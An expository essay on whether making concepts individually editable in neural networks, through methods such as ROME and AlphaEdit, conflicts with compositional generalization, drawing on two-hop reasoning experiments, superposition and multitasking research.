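# Does making concepts individually editable cost compositional generalization?

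## How networks represent concepts and how recombination is tested

Compositional generalization is a trained system's ability to correctly handle new combinations of things it learned separately. Someone who knows the word "purple" and has seen a giraffe can recognize a purple giraffe at first sight, and much of the usefulness of neural networks depends on a similar ability. Researchers also want to be able to change or delete a single concept or fact in a network without changing anything else. A developer could then correct an outdated fact or remove dangerous knowledge without retraining the network. These two aims may conflict, because networks seem to handle new combinations by sharing one representation of a concept across many computations, and a shared representation is hard to change without affecting the other computations that use it.

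Suppose a language model has learned that a woman called Lena is a citizen of Norway, and an engineer edits it to answer "Japan" when asked about her citizenship. The correct answer to "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?" then changes from the king of Norway to the emperor of Japan. Nobody taught the model a sentence connecting Lena with an emperor, so unless it guesses, it can only answer correctly by combining the new fact about Lena with an old one about Japan.

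A good edit changes everything that depends on the edited fact (propagation) and leaves everything else alone, such as Lena's birthday or the capital of Japan. Unwanted changes to unrelated facts are called spillover. A concept is individually editable if one can change it with full propagation and no spillover. Giving Lena's record a private copy of "Japan" that nothing else in the network reads would be a crude guard against spillover, but the copy would have no link to the emperor, so the network would fail the second question.

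### Concepts as directions

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones. The model computes new hidden states for every input, but its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer adds, stay the same. An edit to the weights therefore lasts, while a change to a hidden state affects only the current input.

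The usual assumption about where a concept such as "red" sits among those thousands of numbers is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives it this form:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here h is the hidden state, b is a constant, each v is a unit vector, and each α is the strength of that direction in the current input. To measure a concept, one subtracts b from h and projects the result onto v. To change it, one adds or subtracts a multiple of v until the projection has the desired value.

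How well this works depends on the angles between directions. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, b is zero, "red" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1). An input with red at strength 2 and square at strength 1 gives the hidden state (2, 1). Setting red to zero leaves (0, 1), and square still measures 1. Now suppose "square" is (0.6, 0.8), which is not perpendicular to red. The same input gives (2.6, 0.8). Red measures 2.6, because square adds 0.6 to it, and square measures 2.2. Setting the red measurement to zero leaves (0, 0.8), on which square measures 0.64. The edit targeted only red, but the square measurement fell by about 70%. This spillover occurs because the two directions overlap.

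Networks represent concepts in overlapping directions because they have more concepts to store than dimensions. A thousand-dimensional space has room for at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores additional concepts as directions that are not quite perpendicular. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two concepts in one dimension. The first concept adds one to a single number, and the second subtracts one. A nonlinear reader interprets a positive number as the first concept and a negative number as the second, so it errs only when both are present and cancel. If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, this reader recovers about 99% of the variation in each. A linear reader recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are.

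In a second example from the survey, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent three concepts. The right nonlinear reader can recover any one concept exactly when it is present alone. But if all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no reader can distinguish that state from one with no concepts present. Superposition loses little information as long as the concepts rarely occur together. A test of recombination combines concepts that did not occur together in training, so there is at least some reason to expect problems there.

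A single neuron (one of the numbers in the list) that responds to two concepts does not prove that their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees can make every neuron respond to both concepts, even though the directions stay perpendicular. A successful measurement also does not prove that the network uses the concept. Showing that requires changing the concept's value and checking that the network's behaviour changes with it. The linear representation hypothesis is also looser than its name suggests. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it as a plain sum of one vector per concept, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

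### Facts as triples

"Japan" is a concept, and "Lena is a citizen of Japan" is a fact that relates two concepts. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lena, citizen of, Japan). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats the relation as a function, so that citizen-of(Lena) = Japan and head-of-state(Japan) = the emperor. Answering a two-hop question, which chains two facts, means applying one function to the output of another, as in head-of-state(citizen-of(Lena)). The middle term, Japan, is called the bridge entity and is not named in the question.

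Drawing on earlier work, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) say in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that transformers store facts in their weights in a somewhat localized way, mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's hidden state separately). A model runs through its layers once per token, in order. If layer 20 holds Lena's citizenship and layer 10 holds Japan's head of state, layer 10 has already run by the time layer 20 retrieves "Japan". The model would need another copy of the second fact in a later layer. Layer order is only part of the difficulty, because when Balesni and colleagues forced one small model to learn first facts in earlier layers and second facts in later ones, it still did not chain them.

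### The grid and the held-out cells

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) defines the test exactly, using a grid. The rows might be colours and the columns shapes, with n values of each, which makes n² cells. The model trains on images from only k cells for each value and is tested on the rest. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, it trains on eight combinations and is tested on the other eight. For example, it might be tested on red squares after training on other red shapes and on squares of other colours.

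A model generalizes compositionally to the extent that it is correct on combinations of concept values that did not occur in training, provided that each value occurred there in some other combination. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) adds that, for language tasks, training must also include the rules for combining the parts. For example, a model that has learned to carry out "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" is then tested on "jump twice and turn left". Without these conditions, a model might fail only because it had never seen one of the values or rules.

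The definition doesn't specify how much of the grid T covers, and papers differ widely. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) train simple classifiers on 10% of the combinations for their main comparison of existing models, and they cite an earlier benchmark that trained on a random 70%. A score at 70% coverage is much weaker evidence than the same score at 10%. Their own definition is stricter than the one above, since it requires success from every permitted training set. Both papers score each concept separately and then average, so with two concepts, a model with a reported score of 90% may get both right on only 80% of the images.

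All of this also applies beyond toy grids. In the 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most possible pairs were absent. "Melted apple" is among the pairs that rarely or never occur.

### What a correct answer can hide

A model can get a new combination right without combining concepts. If the test case lies between training cases, for example, the model can interpolate by averaging their answers. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) has a minimal example that rules this out. It has two factors, with training data centred on the points (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and a test at (a, a). The coordinates of any weighted average of the three training points sum to at most a, while those of the test point sum to 2a, so the test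 point does not lie between them. The number of unseen combinations grows fast as factors are added. With ten factors, training on eleven settings (everything off, then each factor on by itself) leaves 1,013 of the 1,024 combinations unseen. By the same reasoning, some grids make poor tests. A model that has seen red squares at positions 3 and 5 can mostly interpolate the answer for position 4.

Memorized answers are a larger worry when the test uses facts. A model may answer "Yoko Ono" to the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" because it went from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Ono, or because its training text often mentions the song and Ono together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-step circuits and shortcut circuits. Experimenters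 exclude the shortcut by inventing facts, or by chaining real facts that no one would have written down together. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used the second method, with questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium.

A model can also combine facts by writing out its reasoning step by step, which is called chain of thought. If it first writes "Lena is a citizen of Japan", the bridge entity, Japan, becomes part of the text, and only a single lookup remains. Because the model combines the facts through the text, a correct answer gives little evidence about whether its internal representations fit together. Balesni and colleagues taught four models invented facts of the form "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" in separate training examples, together with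 worked two-hop examples about other characters. All four models answered new two-hop questions well when allowed to write out the steps, but none did better than chance when they had to answer at once.

Researchers call this second kind of reasoning latent, and models' ability to do it is fairly recent and uneven. Greenblatt measured 9.7% on latent two-hop questions for GPT-4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, and no model he tested was much above chance on four hops. Gemini's score was measured with meaningless filler tokens before the answer, and without them it fell to 46%. Google's interface also doesn't let users turn off Gemini's reasoning, so the model may have done some hidden reasoning. Smaller models do much worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with a prompt that contains three birth years and three statements of the form "born in the same year as", and asks them to name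 a year. Guessing scores 33.3%. The largest transformers tested, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage over guessing vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

In an editing experiment, if a model could not chain facts before the edit, its failure to chain them afterwards is not evidence about the edit's effect.

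### Two kinds of test

Most of the evidence on whether editability reduces compositional generalization comes from attribute grids, mostly with images, and two-hop questions, which require combining single facts into a new chain.

The condition that every part must be familiar turns out to be trickier for facts than for colours. On a grid, a model can only have seen red in combination with some shape. A fact, by contrast, can occur in training entirely on its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on invented triples and on some of the chains that one can build from them. The model learned every single fact. What differed was whether a fact had also occurred inside some training chain:

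| First fact occurred in a training chain | Second fact occurred in a training chain | New chains made of the two |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | eventually all correct |
| no | yes | clear gains, later in training |
| yes | no | near chance throughout |
| no | no | near chance throughout |

The outcome depends on the second fact. Lena's case belongs in the second row because her new citizenship has never been part of a chain, but the model has presumably had plenty of practice going from "Japan" to other things. Balesni and colleagues tested a similar case. They taught Llama 3 8B, a small open model, facts that tie fictional people to real things, for instance that a woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop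 questions without writing out any intermediate steps. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, it knew both facts for about 64% of the questions. It therefore joined them a little under a third of the time, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

The last row has a counterpart in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026). The paper's models learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. For some of them, the pretraining text also included chained statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The best version of the GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of new chained questions about people in this group. For people outside it, accuracy stayed at about 1%, whatever the format of the extra text, although the model still answered 82% of questions about a single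 fact.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what changes inside their model when chaining begins to work. They replaced the fifth-layer hidden state that represents the bridge entity with a hidden state for the same entity taken from a different fact. If the model still gave the right final answer, the two states were interchangeable. Early in training they mostly were not, because the model represented the same entity differently in each context, which is a kind of copying. The success rate of the swap then rose together with accuracy on new chains, as the model came to reuse one representation of the entity across many computations. This is fairly direct evidence that sharing and recombination are linked, although the model is small, its world is invented, and the joint rise does not prove that one causes the other. Copies also make editing harder, since changing one leaves the others as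 they were.

### Separating lost composition from general damage

If a model does worse on two-hop questions after an edit, the edit may have impaired its ability to combine facts, or it may just have erased some facts. Erased facts lower two-hop scores because each answer depends on two facts. A model that answers 90% of single questions correctly will answer about 81% of two-hop questions correctly even if it combines facts perfectly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that errors compound multiplicatively in this way in a one-layer transformer, over as many as four hops. The same calculation can show that missing facts don't fully explain a low score. A model in the study by Karmim and colleagues answered 97% of single questions correctly, so compounding alone would leave it at about 94% on two-hop questions, but it scored close to zero.

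A cleaner method is to check, for each chain, whether the model knows the individual facts. Balesni and colleagues describe an earlier measure that does this, the compositionality gap, which counts the two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both of the underlying single questions. Composition-specific loss applies the same idea before and after an edit. Among the chains that the model answered correctly before the edit and for which it still knows all the individual facts, it is the share that the model now gets wrong.

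Say a model answers 120 chains correctly before an edit, none of which ought to change. Afterwards the counts are these:

| | Chains | Still answered |
|---|---|---|
| At least one single fact lost | 40 | 0 |
| Both single facts intact | 80 | 60 |
| All | 120 | 60 |

The raw loss is 60 out of 120 chains, or 50%. The composition-specific loss is 20 out of the 80 chains whose facts both survived, or 25%. The other 40 lost chains failed because a fact was missing. If facts disappear independently of one another, an edit that wipes out only 18% of them breaks a third of all two-link chains. Dividing the 20 composition failures by all 120 chains would give 17%, but that figure shrinks as the general damage grows, because a chain with a missing fact can't count as a failure of composition.

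The zero in the first row is an assumption. In a real experiment, the model may still answer a few of those 40 chains correctly. These are worth checking, because a model that answers a chain without one of its links has probably memorized the answer or guessed it. The 25% also needs a control. The model may have answered some of the 120 chains correctly by luck the first time, and an unedited model would fail a few if asked again in different words. If it failed 8 of the 80, the edit would account for only about 15 of the 25 percentage points. For chains that run through the edited fact, the correct answer after the edit is the new one, so a model that still names the king of Norway has failed.

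## What it takes to edit one concept and nothing else

An edit to a single fact or concept has to meet three requirements. The model has to give the new answer, such as "Japan" for Lena's citizenship, however someone words the question. The edit also has to change everything that follows from the new fact or concept. Finally, it has to leave everything else unchanged, which papers call locality.

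Published scores mostly cover the first and third. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, which later papers still use. An edit counts as taking hold if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases. The locality test checks that similar subjects that share the old answer keep it. If an edit moves Paris to Italy, for example, Marseille should still be in France. Papers in this field usually call the paraphrase score "generalization", so a high generalization score is no evidence of propagation.

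A locality test's ability to detect damage depends heavily on which unrelated facts it uses. On an older question set, which drew those facts from a wide pool, every editing method that Meng and colleagues tried scored between 23% and 25% on locality. The unedited model scored 24%, so the test could hardly have detected damage. On CounterFact's close neighbours, plain fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) cut the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL from 78% to 40%.

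### Consequences that nobody can settle

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an edit that has to change other facts too. If someone edits a model so that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, won the NBA basketball league's 1998 Most Valuable Player award, Jordan's total has to drop from five awards to four, and Miller's has to rise from zero to one. The edited sentence mentions neither total, but a model that kept the old ones would contradict itself. Most facts have consequences of this kind, so an edit with no further effects is usually wrong.

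Other consequences are much less clear. Did Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, still reach the finals that year? Did Miller play for the Bulls? Should the advertising slogan "Be like Mike" become "Be like Reggie"? The edit is compatible with Miller having a better season with his own team and little else changing, but also with Jordan being injured and the Bulls collapsing without him.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that such cases are common. It treats editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives. A model that learns Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere. Learning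 that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The right response also depends on background beliefs, so two models could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same edit.

This is a strong argument against making perfect propagation a general goal, because many edits have no complete set of correct answers to test against. It is weaker for cases like Jordan's total or Lena's head of state, where the new answer follows from the edit and facts it leaves unchanged. A tester can score those consequences, check that clearly unrelated facts stay fixed, and leave out the undetermined consequences. Some of the difficulty also arises because almost all evaluations change true answers into false ones, a practice Hase and colleagues themselves criticize. If the prime minister really moves house,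 a correct new address exists, but the engineer still has to supply it because it doesn't follow from the old one being wrong.

They get around the problem by building a small world in which the right consequences are known. They generate sentences in which, for example, attending a certain architecture school makes someone more likely to be an architect. They train a transformer on these sentences from scratch, edit it, and compare its probabilities with those that Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) gives for the same data. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. This method gives a clear standard even for consequences that are merely probable, but it works only in a world whose rules the researchers wrote.

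### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, in the same 2022 paper. Later methods work better, but they build on its algebra. ROME treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. The MLP first turns the hidden state into a list of neuron activations, called the key, k. A weight matrix W then multiplies the key to produce a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. When the model reads the name "Lena", the key identifies her and the value carries what this layer has stored about her.

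To change the stored information, one chooses a new value v* and looks for a weight change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v*. This means that Δk has to equal v* − Wk, the gap between the new value and the old one. Many matrices satisfy this condition. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) give the edit in this simple form in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. The term kᵀk is the squared length of the key k, so multiplying Δ by k gives exactly v* − Wk. The edit is called "rank-one" because every column of Δ is a multiple of one vector.

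The same matrix also acts on every other key. For another key q, the output of the layer changes by

Δq = (v* − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

If both keys have length one, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A perpendicular key gets none of the change, while a key with cosine 0.3 gets 30% of it, whatever that key represents.

The full version of ROME reduces this effect on average. It uses a matrix C, computed from a large sample of keys that the model produces on Wikipedia text, and replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. Of all the edits that produce v* exactly, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the sampled keys, but the effect on any particular key could still be large.

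ROME computes k by averaging the key over 50 short random lead-ins, each followed by the subject's name. It finds v* by a gradient search for a value that makes the model output "Japan", with a penalty if the model's continuations of "Lena is a" change. Something like this penalty is necessary because a transformer processes text from left to right. In "Lena is a citizen of" and "Lena was born on", the name comes before the relation, so the key at her name is the same in both. Since no choice of key can separate her citizenship from her birthday there, the new value has to change her citizenship and preserve her birthday.

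### Shielding other keys

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, replaces protection on average with a constraint: the edit must not change the output for any protected key. Let P be the matrix that strips from a vector everything that some weighted sum of the protected keys could produce. Then Pk is the part of the edited key that is left over, and the smallest edit that is exact for k and leaves the protected keys alone is

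Δ = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

Every protected key is perpendicular to Pk, so its output doesn't change. The edited key still gets the whole of v* − Wk. The cost is that the edit has to push harder, because it can only use the leftover part of the key. With one protected key at cosine c, and both keys of length one, the leftover part has length √(1 − c²), and the weight change grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²):

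| Cosine between the two keys | Share of the change that the second key gets without protection | Size of the protected edit relative to the plain one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 7.09 |
| 1 | 100% | no exact solution |

When the edited and protected keys have a cosine of 0.3, protection barely increases the size of the change. At 0.9, the larger change can do real harm to unprotected keys. The worst case is a third key that points exactly along the part of the edited key left after removing its overlap with the protected key. This third key has a cosine of 0.44 with the edited key, so it would receive 44% of the intended change from the plain edit, but it receives 229% from the protected edit.

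An exact solution can also disappear when no single protected key is very close to the edited one. Suppose the protected keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the edited key is (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Any weight change that has no effect on the two protected keys also has no effect on their weighted sum, so it can't make the edit. In general, no exact protected edit exists if the edited key is a weighted sum of the protected keys. In a space with a thousand dimensions, a thousand protected keys in independent directions are enough to rule out every exact edit.

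Real models are close to this situation. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the layer has dimensions, and note that truly unused directions are rare. They therefore count a direction as free if the sampled keys hardly use it (an eigenvalue below 0.01). They also penalize large weight changes, so the edit no longer has to reach v* exactly. For a single edit, their formula works out to giving the edited key a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested change, where s = kᵀPk. With a key of length one and a protected neighbour at cosine 0.9, that is only 16%. Real keys can be much longer, which makes the shortfall smaller, but the edit still weakens as the free part of the key shrinks, instead of growing without limit.

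AlphaEdit's guarantee is thus approximate and covers only the sampled keys, but the method works far better than ROME over long runs of edits. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer about 99% of the time. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89% before editing to 68%, compared with 49% under ROME. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these scores and found that performance stayed steady up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

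Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, derives a general limit from the spanning problem. Under superposition, a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so an exact edit to one concept can't leave every other concept unchanged. The algebra is sound, provided that the other concepts' keys span the space. Guo also calculates that Llama-2 7B can take only about 13 plain ROME edits before the interference passes a set tolerance. That number is much less general, because it rises from 6 to 19 as the tolerance rises from 0.05 to 0.15. AlphaEdit also manages thousands of edits, which suggests that a model can take many more edits if they are slightly inexact and use little-used directions.

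### Overlap carries wanted changes too

An edit depends on overlap between keys to reach reworded questions, although that overlap has so far looked like a nuisance. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the key for an editing prompt with the key for a reworded version of it, using 500 cases and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The average cosine fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. If the keys have equal length, the plain formula gives the reworded question about 80% of the change at layer 5 and about half of it at layer 25. Accuracy on reworded questions also fell, from 92.5% when ROME edited layer 5 to 31.7% when it edited layer 20, in one set of 240 edits. Late edits also leave fewer layers in which the model can use the new information, so the weaker overlap may not explain the whole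 drop.

The formula cannot distinguish a reworded question about Lena from a question about someone else if their keys are equally similar to the edited key. If both have cosine 0.5 to it, both get half the change. Making all keys perpendicular, if it were possible, would eliminate this kind of spillover, but the edit would then work in only one wording.

The overlap between keys also doesn't reliably match which other facts an edit should change. Nishi and colleagues point out that changing who someone's parent is should also change the parent of that person's siblings. But a sibling has a different name and so a different key, and the edit affects that key only as much as the two keys overlap. An unrelated person with a similar key could be affected more than the sibling. Meng and colleagues similarly report that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change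 "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the model stores the two directions separately and each needs its own edit.

For an edit to pass all three tests this way, keys would have to overlap for facts that should change together and for no others. An editing method can protect some keys from the edit after training, but training determines which keys are similar.

### Four meanings of "localized"

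ROME and AlphaEdit belong to a family of methods that first locate a fact and then edit it. When researchers say that a fact is localized in some part of a network, they may mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The fact can be found there | A simple reader recovers it from that part's activity | The model never uses it |
| The fact is stored there | Disrupting or restoring that part changes whether the model recalls the fact | Other parts hold copies |
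| The fact is editable there | A change to those weights alone passes the three tests | The old fact survives elsewhere, outweighed by the new one |
| The fact is removable there | After a change to those weights, no prompt or further training brings it back | The change damaged other things |

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which brought it back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This shows only where the information passes through, because the procedure restores hidden states and doesn't change the weights. But edits also worked best, on average,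 in the same middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where individual facts are stored predicts where edits to them will succeed, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. Many of these facts appeared to sit outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a follow-up method edit, yet edits in that range still worked on them. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the strength of the tracing signal and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

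ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which weakens the finding a little because there was not much failure for tracing to predict. Still, the finding held when edits were scored on paraphrases and neighbouring facts instead, and when other editing methods were used. It also held in attempts to erase facts rather than replace them, where one would expect the storage location to matter most. Across all these variants, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The experiments used short factual prompts and no model larger than GPT-J, so the result may not carry over to current models.

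Hase and colleagues suggest as an explanation that each layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. In their account, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to store it.

If edits work by outweighing the old fact, a fact can be editable in a place where it can't be removed. Some evidence for this comes from He and colleagues, who found that in 46% of cases the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next tokens after a ROME edit. Part of that may be coincidence, since a question about someone's country has a limited number of plausible answers, but the result would be surprising if the edit had deleted the old fact.

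Most direct comparisons so far are between where a fact is stored and where it can be edited. Much less evidence exists on whether a fact can be edited well where it can be found, and as of August 2026 nobody seems to have rigorously measured finding, storage and editability together. A clean direction for a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept can be edited there.

### Concepts that may not be separate units

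A network may not always contain a separate thing to edit. A chess program that searches through thousands of positions can rank one move above another without having stored that ranking before the search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that a system behaves as if it held a rule although none of its components represents the rule. Some of the knowledge in language models could be tacit too. It is also unclear where one concept stops and the next begins. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and a researcher who lists a network's concepts in ever finer detail may end up counting "red circle" as a separate concept even though the network builds it from "red" and "circle".

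A model may represent even an ordinary concept only by its position in a larger structure. Nishi and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, arranges the days of the week in one ring and the months in another. Moving "Tuesday" on the ring of days changes its relation to every other day.

A similar doubt applies to facts. A model trained on text by many authors might reproduce the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. It would then have no single belief about Lena to edit. Hase and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that when an edit fails to propagate, the fault may lie with the editing method, with a model that was never consistent, or with this kind of imitation.

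One reply is that the three tests concern behaviour. They require a change to the weights that gives the right results, but that change can involve more than one neuron or direction. ROME's edit, for example, generally alters every entry of a large matrix. Researchers have also found many concepts for which changing a single direction changes a model's behaviour as expected, so the doubt can't apply to every concept.

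This fixes the definition, but it doesn't show that a suitable change exists for every concept, or that anyone could find it. In the chess program, there may be no small change that reverses one preference and keeps all the others. With the days of the week, the consequences of a change are again undetermined, because nobody can say which other days should stay where they are if Tuesday moves.

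## The argument that separating concepts prevents their reuse

The argument that editing and recombination conflict has three premises:

1. A network handles new combinations by sharing representations between many computations.
2. An engineer can change one concept alone only if its representation is separate from the rest.
3. Separate representations are not shared.

If all three are true, a network whose concepts are individually editable must be worse at compositional generalization.

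The first two premises are plausible. In Zhang and colleagues' small transformer, accuracy on new chains of facts rose together with the reuse of one representation of the bridge entity. In the two-dimensional example, erasing "red" also changed "square" because their directions overlapped. The first premise has exceptions, since a transformer may need a second copy of a fact in a later layer before it can chain that fact to another. Premise 3 is a bigger problem, even though it sounds true by definition, because "shared" and "separate" each have two meanings and the argument switches between them.

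### What sharing costs when tasks run together

The best support for the argument comes from research on why people can do some pairs of tasks at once and not others. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, describe a 1975 experiment in which people soon learned to repeat spoken words while typing a written text. Even after long practice, they found it almost impossible to type the spoken words while reading the written text aloud. Both versions involve listening, reading, speaking and typing, but in the easy version, repeating needs only the sounds of words and typing needs only their spelling. In the hard version, each task needs both sounds and spelling.

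Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, illustrate the two extremes of sharing representations with a set of nine tasks. Each task pairs one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) with one type of response (a word, a key press or a pointing movement). A network can represent each feature once for all three responses, which takes three internal representations, or separately for each task, which takes nine. If the network with three has to name the colour and press the key for the shape at the same time, the colour interferes with the choice of key, because the representation of colour also feeds the keys. The network with nine can avoid this by activating only the colour representation that leads to words.

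Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, tested this in simulations. Their networks also had nine tasks, each of which read five input numbers and chose one of five answers. They varied how many inputs the tasks shared, from none to all five, and trained 100 networks at each level. They then switched on two tasks at once. The more inputs the tasks shared, the more similar their internal representations became, and the worse the networks performed two tasks together.

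The same paper derives the trade-off for a simplified linear network with M kinds of input and M kinds of response, in which the designer decides which units are active for each task. If the network can do at most Q tasks at once, the time t that it needs to learn them all follows

t² ∝ Q / M

Sharing speeds up learning because every task that uses an input helps train the same weights. With nine kinds of input and response, a network that fully separates its tasks can do nine at once, but takes three times as long to learn as a network that shares everything and can do only one at a time.

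Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, found the same pattern in a deeper network that controlled a simulated drone. The network used either a GPS position or a camera image to identify an object's type or its location in the picture. This gave four tasks, of which the network could do at most two at once. They fixed the share of hidden units that all tasks used, from 0% to 100%. More sharing made learning faster but led to more errors when the network did two tasks at once. Some errors remained even at 0%, so shared units weren't the only cause. In another experiment, they trained networks to do two tasks at once for part of their training. The more of this training a network got, the less similar its task representations became and the more slowly it learned.

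These results are solid evidence of a trade-off between learning speed and doing several tasks at once. But learning nine tasks quickly is different from getting an untrained combination right. The interference is also different from spillover, because it goes away when the network does one task at a time or, as Ravi and colleagues point out, when several copies of the network each do one task. An edit to the weights affects every later use, however few tasks run at once.

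Other papers state the trade-off more broadly. In *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) set multitasking against learning and generalization. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) comes closest to the argument about editing. According to that paper, models that use a separate code for each combination of task components can protect tasks from one another but generalize less well, while models that reuse components generalize but risk interference. This interference includes forgetting, in which learning one task damages another. Forgetting is much more like spillover because learning changes the weights.

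Doing several tasks at once doesn't always favour separation, though. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), recurrent networks (networks that process their input step by step) that did several tasks at once learned one representation that served all of them. When a cue selected one task at a time, the networks tended to learn separate solutions. This is the reverse of what Ravi and colleagues found. The likely reason is that the tasks in the 2024 paper all depend on the same underlying variables, so they all need the shared units to hold the same values. The drone's paired tasks had different inputs, which competed for the same units.

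### Reuse and overlap

"Shared" can mean that many computations read one representation of red, which is reuse. It can also mean that red and square use some of the same neurons or directions, which is overlap. "Separate" is ambiguous in a similar way. Red can be separate from square, or the red that a network uses for naming objects can be separate from the red that it uses for sorting them. The two distinctions give four kinds of network:

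| | Red has one representation that all uses read | Red has a copy for each use |
|---|---|---|
| Red doesn't overlap with other concepts | One edit changes red everywhere and nothing else | Each use needs its own edit, and nothing else changes |
| Red overlaps with other concepts | One edit changes red everywhere and disturbs other concepts | Each use needs its own edit, and each edit disturbs other concepts |

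Under premise 1, recombination needs reuse, which favours the left column. Under premise 2, clean editing needs concepts that don't overlap, which favours the top row. The top left cell meets both requirements, so the two premises don't conflict. To show a conflict, the argument needs a further premise that removing overlap between concepts also splits each concept into copies. That might be true of some training methods, but it isn't true by definition.

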